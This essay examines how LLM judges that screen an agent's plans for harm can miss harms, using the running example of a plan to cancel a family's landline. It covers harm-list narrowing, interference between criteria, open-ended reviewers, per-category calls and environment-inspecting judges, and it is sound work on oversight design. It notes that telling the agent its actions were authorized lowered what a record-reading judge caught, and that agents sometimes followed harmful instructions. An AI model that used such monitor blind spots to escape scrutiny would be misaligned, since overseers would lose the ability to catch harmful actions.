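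A fairer test would change the number of entries without changing what they cover. A researcher could list passwords, access rights and malware as one entry, then as three, and compare how many harms the judge reports in the same plans. Until someone runs such a test, a request to "name the category" seems more likely than the list's length to make a judge stop after one harm, because the wording suggests only one answer.

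### When one verdict changes another

When a judge gives verdicts on several criteria in one answer, its verdict on one can also change because of the others. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference and measures it by keeping the conversation and one criterion the same while changing the other criteria. It compares judging a criterion alone with judging it in a set, small sets with larger ones, and different orders of the same set. It also adds criteria from unrelated conversations.

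The table shows three of those comparisons for Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with yes-or-no criteria.

| Change to the criteria | Single verdicts that stayed the same | Conversations where every verdict stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Judged together instead of separately | 88.7% | 36% |
| Put in a different order | 90.0% | 42% |
| Unrelated criteria added | 89.2% | 42% |

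The 36% sounds worse than it is. Each conversation had up to ten criteria, and one changed verdict was enough to break the match. If about one verdict in nine changes independently, the chance that a conversation with eight or nine criteria keeps them all is

0.887^8.5 ≈ 36%

Still, one in nine is too many for chance to explain, because repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time.

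Reordering the criteria changed almost as many verdicts as judging them together did, so interference doesn't require any new content. Interference grew little with the number of criteria on HealthBench, where agreement with the separate verdicts fell from 89.5% for sets of two to 88.4% for sets of eight. It grew more on ResearchQA, which uses scores from 0 to 4. The average difference between separate and joint scores there rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

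Interference between categories complicates any experiment that deletes one from a harm list. Removing "privacy" might change the judge's verdict on "security", even though the wording for security stays the same. This is another reason to include a control list with an irrelevant entry deleted.

The study also suggests how an early finding could influence a later one. In ten samples, while Qwen3-14B wrote about the second criterion, about 17% of its measured attention went to what it had already written about the first. This attention could raise or lower a score. In one example, judging three criteria together raised the score on the first from 3 to 4 and lowered the score on the second from 3 to 2.

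Finding one harm early might even make a judge report more harms. Human raters show a halo effect, in which their impression of one quality affects their ratings of others, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites it as a reason to judge criteria separately. *Multi-Crit* (2025) reports that GPT-4o followed criteria less well when it judged several at once. The paper attributes this to a tendency for verdicts written in one answer to favour the same side. A judge with that tendency might become more suspicious of the whole plan after finding the password, which is the opposite of satisfaction of search.

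The halo effect in models may be no larger than in people. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), models and two human raters scored essays on the same traits, and no model showed a larger effect than the more affected of the two humans. According to the paper, the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it, so figures from different studies can't be compared.

When judging criteria together changes a verdict, the new verdict isn't necessarily worse. Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77% of HealthBench verdicts when it judged the criteria together and 73% when it judged them separately. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that twelve judges required to give reasons scored 3.0 points lower on average with separate calls than with joint calls.

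### Several flaws in one file

None of the experiments described so far varied the number of problems to find. Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) varied it in *Beyond Single Bugs*, using computer code. They had a language model plant one, three, five or nine security flaws in long program files, then gave five models definitions of 25 kinds of flaw and told them to identify all that were present. The table shows the results for two of the models on files written in C. The average number of flaws found is the published rate multiplied by the number planted.

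| Flaws planted | Llama 3.3 70B: share found | Average number | GPT-4o mini: share found | Average number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 0.9 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 62% | 1.9 | 53% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 54% | 2.7 | 40% | 2.0 |
| 9 | 46% | 4.2 | 30% | 2.7 |

Pushkar and colleagues describe this as "giving up" after finding a few flaws. The models didn't stop at the first flaw, since the average number found kept rising. The share found may also have fallen for other reasons. The researchers didn't check that every flaw had made it into the code, and if the planting model inserted only six of the nine, a perfect detector would score 67%. Planting nine of the 25 kinds in one file also means using some that suit the file poorly and may be harder to recognise.

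The pattern didn't hold in every language. In Python, Llama found 51% of flaws when a file had one and 59% when it had nine. (Mistral's published Python figures are identical to its C figures, which looks like a copying error.) The researchers also had no matched files in which one flaw stayed the same while others were added or removed.

### Counting letters

Newer models did much better in a simple visual task. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to count the black Ts among black Ls in 300 images, each with one to four Ts. If finding one T made the next harder to find, the models should have counted too few, especially in images with several Ts.

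Claude gave the exact number of Ts in 96.7% of images and GPT-5.5 in 99.3%, and neither had a significant tendency to undercount. Both used more reasoning tokens, the text a model generates before its answer, as the number of Ts and the total number of letters grew. GPT-5.5 used more than a thousand per image in the most crowded displays. A judge that has to answer immediately, like the first stage of Anthropic's classifier, can't reason longer about harder cases.

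The question also gave the models no reason to stop early, because counting Ts means continuing after the first one. A judge deciding whether a plan is unsafe has its answer as soon as it finds the password. In another task, the models only had to say whether an image contained a red T. Each additional letter lengthened GPT-5.5's reasoning more when the T was there than when it wasn't. People show the reverse pattern, because they have to search more fully to rule a target out. Wick suggests that the model may spend its effort justifying a target it has found, or end the search early when it is going to answer "no". But when the letters were all black, GPT-5.5 showed the human pattern, using about 12.5 extra tokens per letter when there was no T and 3.8 when there was one. So it doesn't seem to have a fixed habit of stopping early.

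Letters are a poor substitute for harms. Every T looks the same and counts as a T whatever surrounds it, but the morning call matters only once the judge connects it with the grandmother and the plan to cancel the line. The password and the call also have little in common, so learning to spot one wouldn't help the judge spot the other.

### The strict sense

Shin uses the term more loosely, calling a narrow task "a deliberately induced satisfaction of search". There, the instruction causes the omission, not the nodule. The results under the open instruction in the same experiment are better evidence about the strict effect. The models reported almost every critical finding even though each description also contained a nodule, so the nodule can have caused few omissions, if any. But a collapsed lung is much harder to overlook than a daily phone call, so the result may not hold for less obvious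 harms.

By the strict definition, none of these experiments demonstrates satisfaction of search in a language model. The only result that might is the falling detection rate for code flaws, but the files in that comparison weren't matched. Even a judge that kept looking could leave the grandmother out of its verdict if it had to answer with a single category, was given a suggested number of errors, or saw the criteria in a different order.

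## Which prompt designs keep a list's benefits without the narrowing?

A judge can leave the grandmother's call out of its answer because it failed to identify the harm, its instructions excluded that harm, it stopped after finding the password problem, or it was not given the call records. No single change to the prompt fixes all four causes. The five designs below all still use a list of harms.

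| Design | What it could fix | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-all option | Scope restriction | Almost none |
| Open question before the list | Narrowing, scope restriction | A second prompt and longer answers |
| Independent open-ended reviewer | Narrowing, scope restriction, satisfaction of search | A second model call and more false alerts |
| One call per category | Satisfaction of search, answers with room for only one harm | One call for each category |
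| Judge that inspects the environment | Missing information | Many steps for each check |

### Adding "other" to the list

The simplest change is to end the list with "other harm", so that a judge that notices an unlisted harm has somewhere to record it. But "other" gives no hint of what to look for. When people judged a fault tree with some causes missing, they moved only part of those causes' share to "all other problems".

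*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that checks chatbot conversations for 14 kinds of problem, such as overconfidence, flattery and mishandled private information. Its judge can also answer "other", but only for a meaningful concern that doesn't fit cleanly into any named category. Over two weeks, the judge checked 6,674 replies to 45 people and flagged 44%. It labelled only 1.4% of the problems it identified as "other", which is roughly 40 or more, since each flagged reply had at least one problem.

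People rarely used the "other" label either. When three annotators applied the same categories to 100 other conversations, they chose it for four of the 111 problems they found (3.6%). Elangovan and colleagues take this as a sign that the named categories cover most problems. They may be right, but annotators who never thought beyond the list would also rarely choose "other". To find out, someone would have to label the same conversations without the list and count the problems that fit none of the 14 categories.

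A question that the judge must answer may work better than an optional "other" label, which the judge can ignore without comment. In the cloud-security experiment by Asgari and colleagues, an open-ended check helped the judge find unforeseen weaknesses, and the judge had to answer it for every report.

### Asking the open question first

Another option is to ask the judge to identify harms of any kind before showing it the list. The list has to come in a later prompt, because a model reads the whole prompt before answering, and a list placed below the open question could still influence the reply.

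For the phone-line plan, the first prompt would contain the plan, its predicted outcome and the records the agent used, followed by:

> Who would be affected if this plan went ahead? For each person, say what would change, whether it could hurt them, and which record shows it. If nobody would be worse off, say so.

Once the judge has answered, the system sends the second prompt:

> Now check the plan for security or privacy harms, financial loss, injury and illegal acts. Also give a verdict on every harm in your first answer, including any that fit none of these categories.

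A judge that answers the first prompt properly would mention the family, who save £20 a month, and the grandmother, who loses her morning call. It would cite the call records and the calendar. The second prompt gives the judge another chance to catch the emailed password. Without the last sentence of that prompt, the judge could describe the grandmother's loss in its first answer and then base its verdict on the list alone.

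The first prompt is organized by person, much as the students' chest checklist was organized by region, so it doesn't exclude any kind of harm.

The evidence for this design is indirect. The models in Shin's experiment reported nearly every critical finding when the instruction was open, but the experiment didn't test an open instruction followed by a narrow one. Medical students who first wrote down their own possible diagnoses did little better than those who didn't.

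Elangovan and colleagues compared ten prompts on 100 conversations, 52 of which had no problem by the researchers' own labels. With a prompt to scan broadly for possible problems and then discard the weak ones, the judge was right about whether a conversation had a problem 74% of the time. That was about the same as with the plain prompt (75%), but the judge was worse at choosing the categories. With another prompt, which asked for a second pass over the chatbot's replies, accuracy fell to 51%, just below the 52% a judge would score by calling every conversation clean.

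All ten prompts showed the judge the categories from the start, so we can't tell from this comparison whether an open question prevents narrowing. The comparison suggests that telling the judge to look again can make its judgments worse overall, probably because it starts to flag trivial things. Asking the judge which record shows each harm might limit this, though nobody seems to have tested it.

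The judge can also see its answer to the open question while it works through the list, so a harm it found earlier could affect its later verdicts. A developer can avoid this by giving the open question to a separate judge.

### A second model that never sees the list

Shin tested a separate reviewer on 24 of the chest descriptions. GPT-4o mini wrote up the nodule in each and left out the critical finding every time. Shin then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each write-up with its original description and an open-ended instruction to flag any critical finding the write-up had omitted. Sonnet flagged all 24 omissions.

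A reviewer that objected to everything would have done that too, so Shin also gave it 24 descriptions with no critical finding. It raised a false alert in three of them (12%), or four if a single adjudicator's opinion was enough to count. None of the three alerts described a nonexistent emergency. One challenged the write-up's nodule classification and follow-up recommendation, and the other two were about missing statements that something was absent or stable. A system that acted only on newly named dangers could have ignored all three.

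With so few cases, the true rate of false alerts could be between about 3% and 32%. The omitted findings were emergencies, which Sonnet reports almost every time under an open instruction, so the perfect recovery rate may not hold for something as ordinary as a daily phone call. Because the reviewer was a different model from the one that wrote the report, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the open prompt.

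A reviewer adds nothing if it misses the same harms as the first judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* suggests this could happen. On 84 of the most confident errors made by Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, three language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Taking the median of several judges' verdicts was never significantly more accurate than using the best judge alone.

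But those judges all read the same criteria. A reviewer that never sees the list of harms can't make errors caused by the list, so its errors may overlap less with the first judge's. The two could still make the same errors because of similar training.

### What the extra catches cost

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 25 are harmful in listed ways and 25 in unlisted ways. The list judge catches 90% of the listed harms and 20% of the unlisted ones, so on average it catches 27.5 harmful actions and misses 22.5. An independent reviewer catches 70% of each kind and wrongly flags 12% of harmless actions. The 12% comes from Shin's test, and the other rates are invented.

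extra catches = 0.70 × 22.5 ≈ 16

false alerts = 0.12 × 9,950 ≈ 1,194

The reviewer raises the share of harmful actions caught from 55% to about 87%, but adds about 76 false alerts for each extra catch. If a person needs two minutes to dismiss each alert, the false alerts take 40 hours in total, or two and a half hours per extra catch. That time would be well spent if the harm were a deleted company database, but few families would spend it to have their phone plans checked.

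The general formula is

false alerts per extra catch = F(1 − p) / (p × M × R)

where p is the share of actions that are harmful, F is the reviewer's false-alarm rate, M is the share of harmful actions that the list judge misses, and R is the share of those misses that the reviewer catches. The table keeps F at 12% and M at 45%.

| Harmful actions in 10,000 | Independent errors (R = 70%) | Errors overlap as much as the assumed rates allow (R = 56%) | Shared blind spots (R = 20%) |
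|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7 | 9 | 25 |
| 50 | 76 | 96 | 265 |
| 5 | 762 | 960 | 2,665 |

The number of harmful actions matters most. When they are ten times rarer, each extra catch costs about ten times as many false alerts.

Overlapping errors do limited damage as long as the reviewer catches 70% of unlisted harms. In the original example, the reviewer catches 17.5 of them and the list judge catches only five, so at least 12.5 of the reviewer's catches must be new. The last column shows a worse case, in which neither model recognises certain harms at all, so the reviewer catches only 20% of what the list judge missed. A developer who had tested the reviewer on obvious emergencies might not discover this until later.

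The overall agreement between two judges won't reveal it either. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that raw agreement can make judges look much more consistent than they are when most cases belong to one class. In this example, if the list judge raised no false alarms, a reviewer that called everything safe would agree with it on 99.7% of actions. The better figure to measure is R, on harmful actions that the list judge is known to miss.

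Reviewing only the riskier actions can reduce the computing power a judge needs. OpenAI does something similar with its own models, using small, fast classifiers to pick out content in areas such as biology and self-harm for a slower reasoning model to judge. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some of its launches.

If a screen passed 1,000 of the 10,000 actions to the reviewer, including all 50 harmful ones, false alerts per extra catch would fall from 76 to about seven. But a screen based on the same list of harms would discard the phone-line plan before the reviewer saw it. Screening by type of action, such as cancelling, deleting, sending or paying, would keep the plan in.

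### One call for each category

A developer can also split the list into separate prompts, one for security, another for privacy, and so on. Finding the password then can't stop the search for other listed harms, and the judge doesn't have to choose a single category. Separate calls also prevent the interference between criteria that *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* measured. Nasrabadi's system similarly uses a small classifier for each type of risk. Each classifier has its own threshold, so a developer can make the system more cautious about one risk without affecting the rest.

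Splitting the list into separate calls doesn't help the judge catch unlisted harms. It could make narrowing worse, because a prompt about security alone resembles Shin's instruction to report only the nodule. The judge could correctly answer "no" in all five calls about the first version of the phone-line plan. Adding a sixth call with an open question would help, but it would bring back the reviewer's false alerts.

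The extra calls may cost less than expected. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, judging each criterion separately cost about 1.8 times as much as judging them all together for the OpenAI and Google models, and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek's. A change in how the provider routed requests may have affected the DeepSeek figure. Most of the texts were short, and on seven of the nine test sets none exceeded 1,114 words. An agent's record can be much longer, so rereading it for every category would add more to the cost.

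Another option, which takes fewer calls, is to ask for independent verdicts in one prompt. *AdaGuard* (2026) instructs the judge to evaluate the input against each numbered policy independently. That instruction may not be enough. *Multi-Crit* included a similar instruction in its joint prompt, that one judgment should not influence another, and GPT-4o still did worse on every measure than it did with separate calls.

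Training may help some models. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* describes training Qwen3-8B to give the same verdicts when judging criteria together as it gives when judging them separately. Agreement on medical conversations rose from 82% to 87%, but the larger Qwen3-32B didn't improve.

### A judge that looks for itself

Prompt wording can't help a judge that never sees the call records. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) gave a judge read-only tools to inspect the computer or website where an agent had been working. On OS-Harm, one of their three test sets, the judge had to list the violations that seemed possible before inspecting anything, then check for evidence of each. It could also pursue problems that weren't on its list.

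The researchers compared this judge with one that read only the record of what the agent did and said, and a third that had both the record and the tools. Within each test set, all three used the same model and the same description of harm.

| Test set | Record only | Environment only | Flagged by either of these two | One judge with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and shell commands (44 harms) | 68% | 89% | 93% | 91% |
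| Web browser (22 harms) | 23% | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| OS-Harm, general computer use (61 harms) | 67% | 64% | 77% | 69% |

The two sources of evidence reveal different harms. In an example from Setia and colleagues, an agent emails a slide deck to the group its user named. The record looks routine, but the group's membership list includes someone outside the company. In other cases, the agent went along with a harmful instruction without changing anything on the computer, so only the record revealed the harm.

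A single judge given all the evidence investigated much less than a judge that had no record to read. On OS-Harm, it used its evidence-gathering tools an average of 7.4 times per case, compared with 18.5 for the other judge. This is the most secure result in the study, since the differences in detection on the first two test sets amount to one or two cases. An agent checking its own plan could have the same problem, because it already has an account of what it is doing and why.

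That account can also mislead. Setia and colleagues kept the harmful command the same but told the agent in the task instructions that everything was authorized. The judge that read the record caught one of six harms with this wording and four of six without it, while the judge that inspected the environment caught all six both times. With so few cases, the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.24).

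Counting a case as harmful whenever either judge flagged it raised false alarms on OS-Harm from 6 to 15 of 86 harmless cases. Human annotators had labelled those cases from the record alone, so a few of the extra alarms may have been real harms the annotators couldn't see. The inspecting judge made about 26 tool calls and cost $0.51 per case with GPT-4.1, or $0.04 with a DeepSeek model.

Setia and colleagues suggest running it once over a set of test tasks to find harms that the existing checks miss, then writing lightweight, fixed checks for those harms. They don't propose it as a live monitor.

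The experiment can't show whether inspection prevents narrowing, because every judge was given a description of harm. The judges also inspected only the results of completed actions. A judge reviewing the agent's plan to cancel the landline would have no damage to find yet, so it would have to look up what the plan affects, starting with who uses the line.

### When to keep a closed list

A closed list is better when the judge is meant to apply a particular rule. OpenAI gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to classify posts about cheating. A judge that also flagged posts for other reasons would be enforcing rules the forum never adopted.

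Fixed rules also make decisions easier to predict and contest. If a system blocks a payment under a written rule, the customer can argue that the rule doesn't apply, and the developer can retest the rule after changing the model. With vague instructions, the result depends much more on the model, as it did when Asgari and colleagues asked for scores on general qualities.

For common harms, a closed list may also be more accurate. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can outperform its judge, which reads a written policy. Developers can collect that many examples only for harms they have already named.

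A developer can keep the closed list for blocking actions and use an open-ended reviewer only to ask questions. If the reviewer could block actions, it would, at Shin's rate, stop about one harmless action in eight. With this design, the phone-line plan would pass the list, and the reviewer would tell the family that someone rings the landline every morning and ask whether to cancel it anyway. If the same unlisted harm kept coming up, the developer could add it to the list.

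The system should also show users what it checked. *Safety Nudges* displayed "No issues detected" when its judge found nothing, and some users took this to mean that the chatbot's answer was accurate or safe. One wrote that it "makes me trust the information more". For the phone-line plan, "no security, privacy, financial, injury or legal problems found" would be more accurate and would give the family some reason to consider other kinds of problems.
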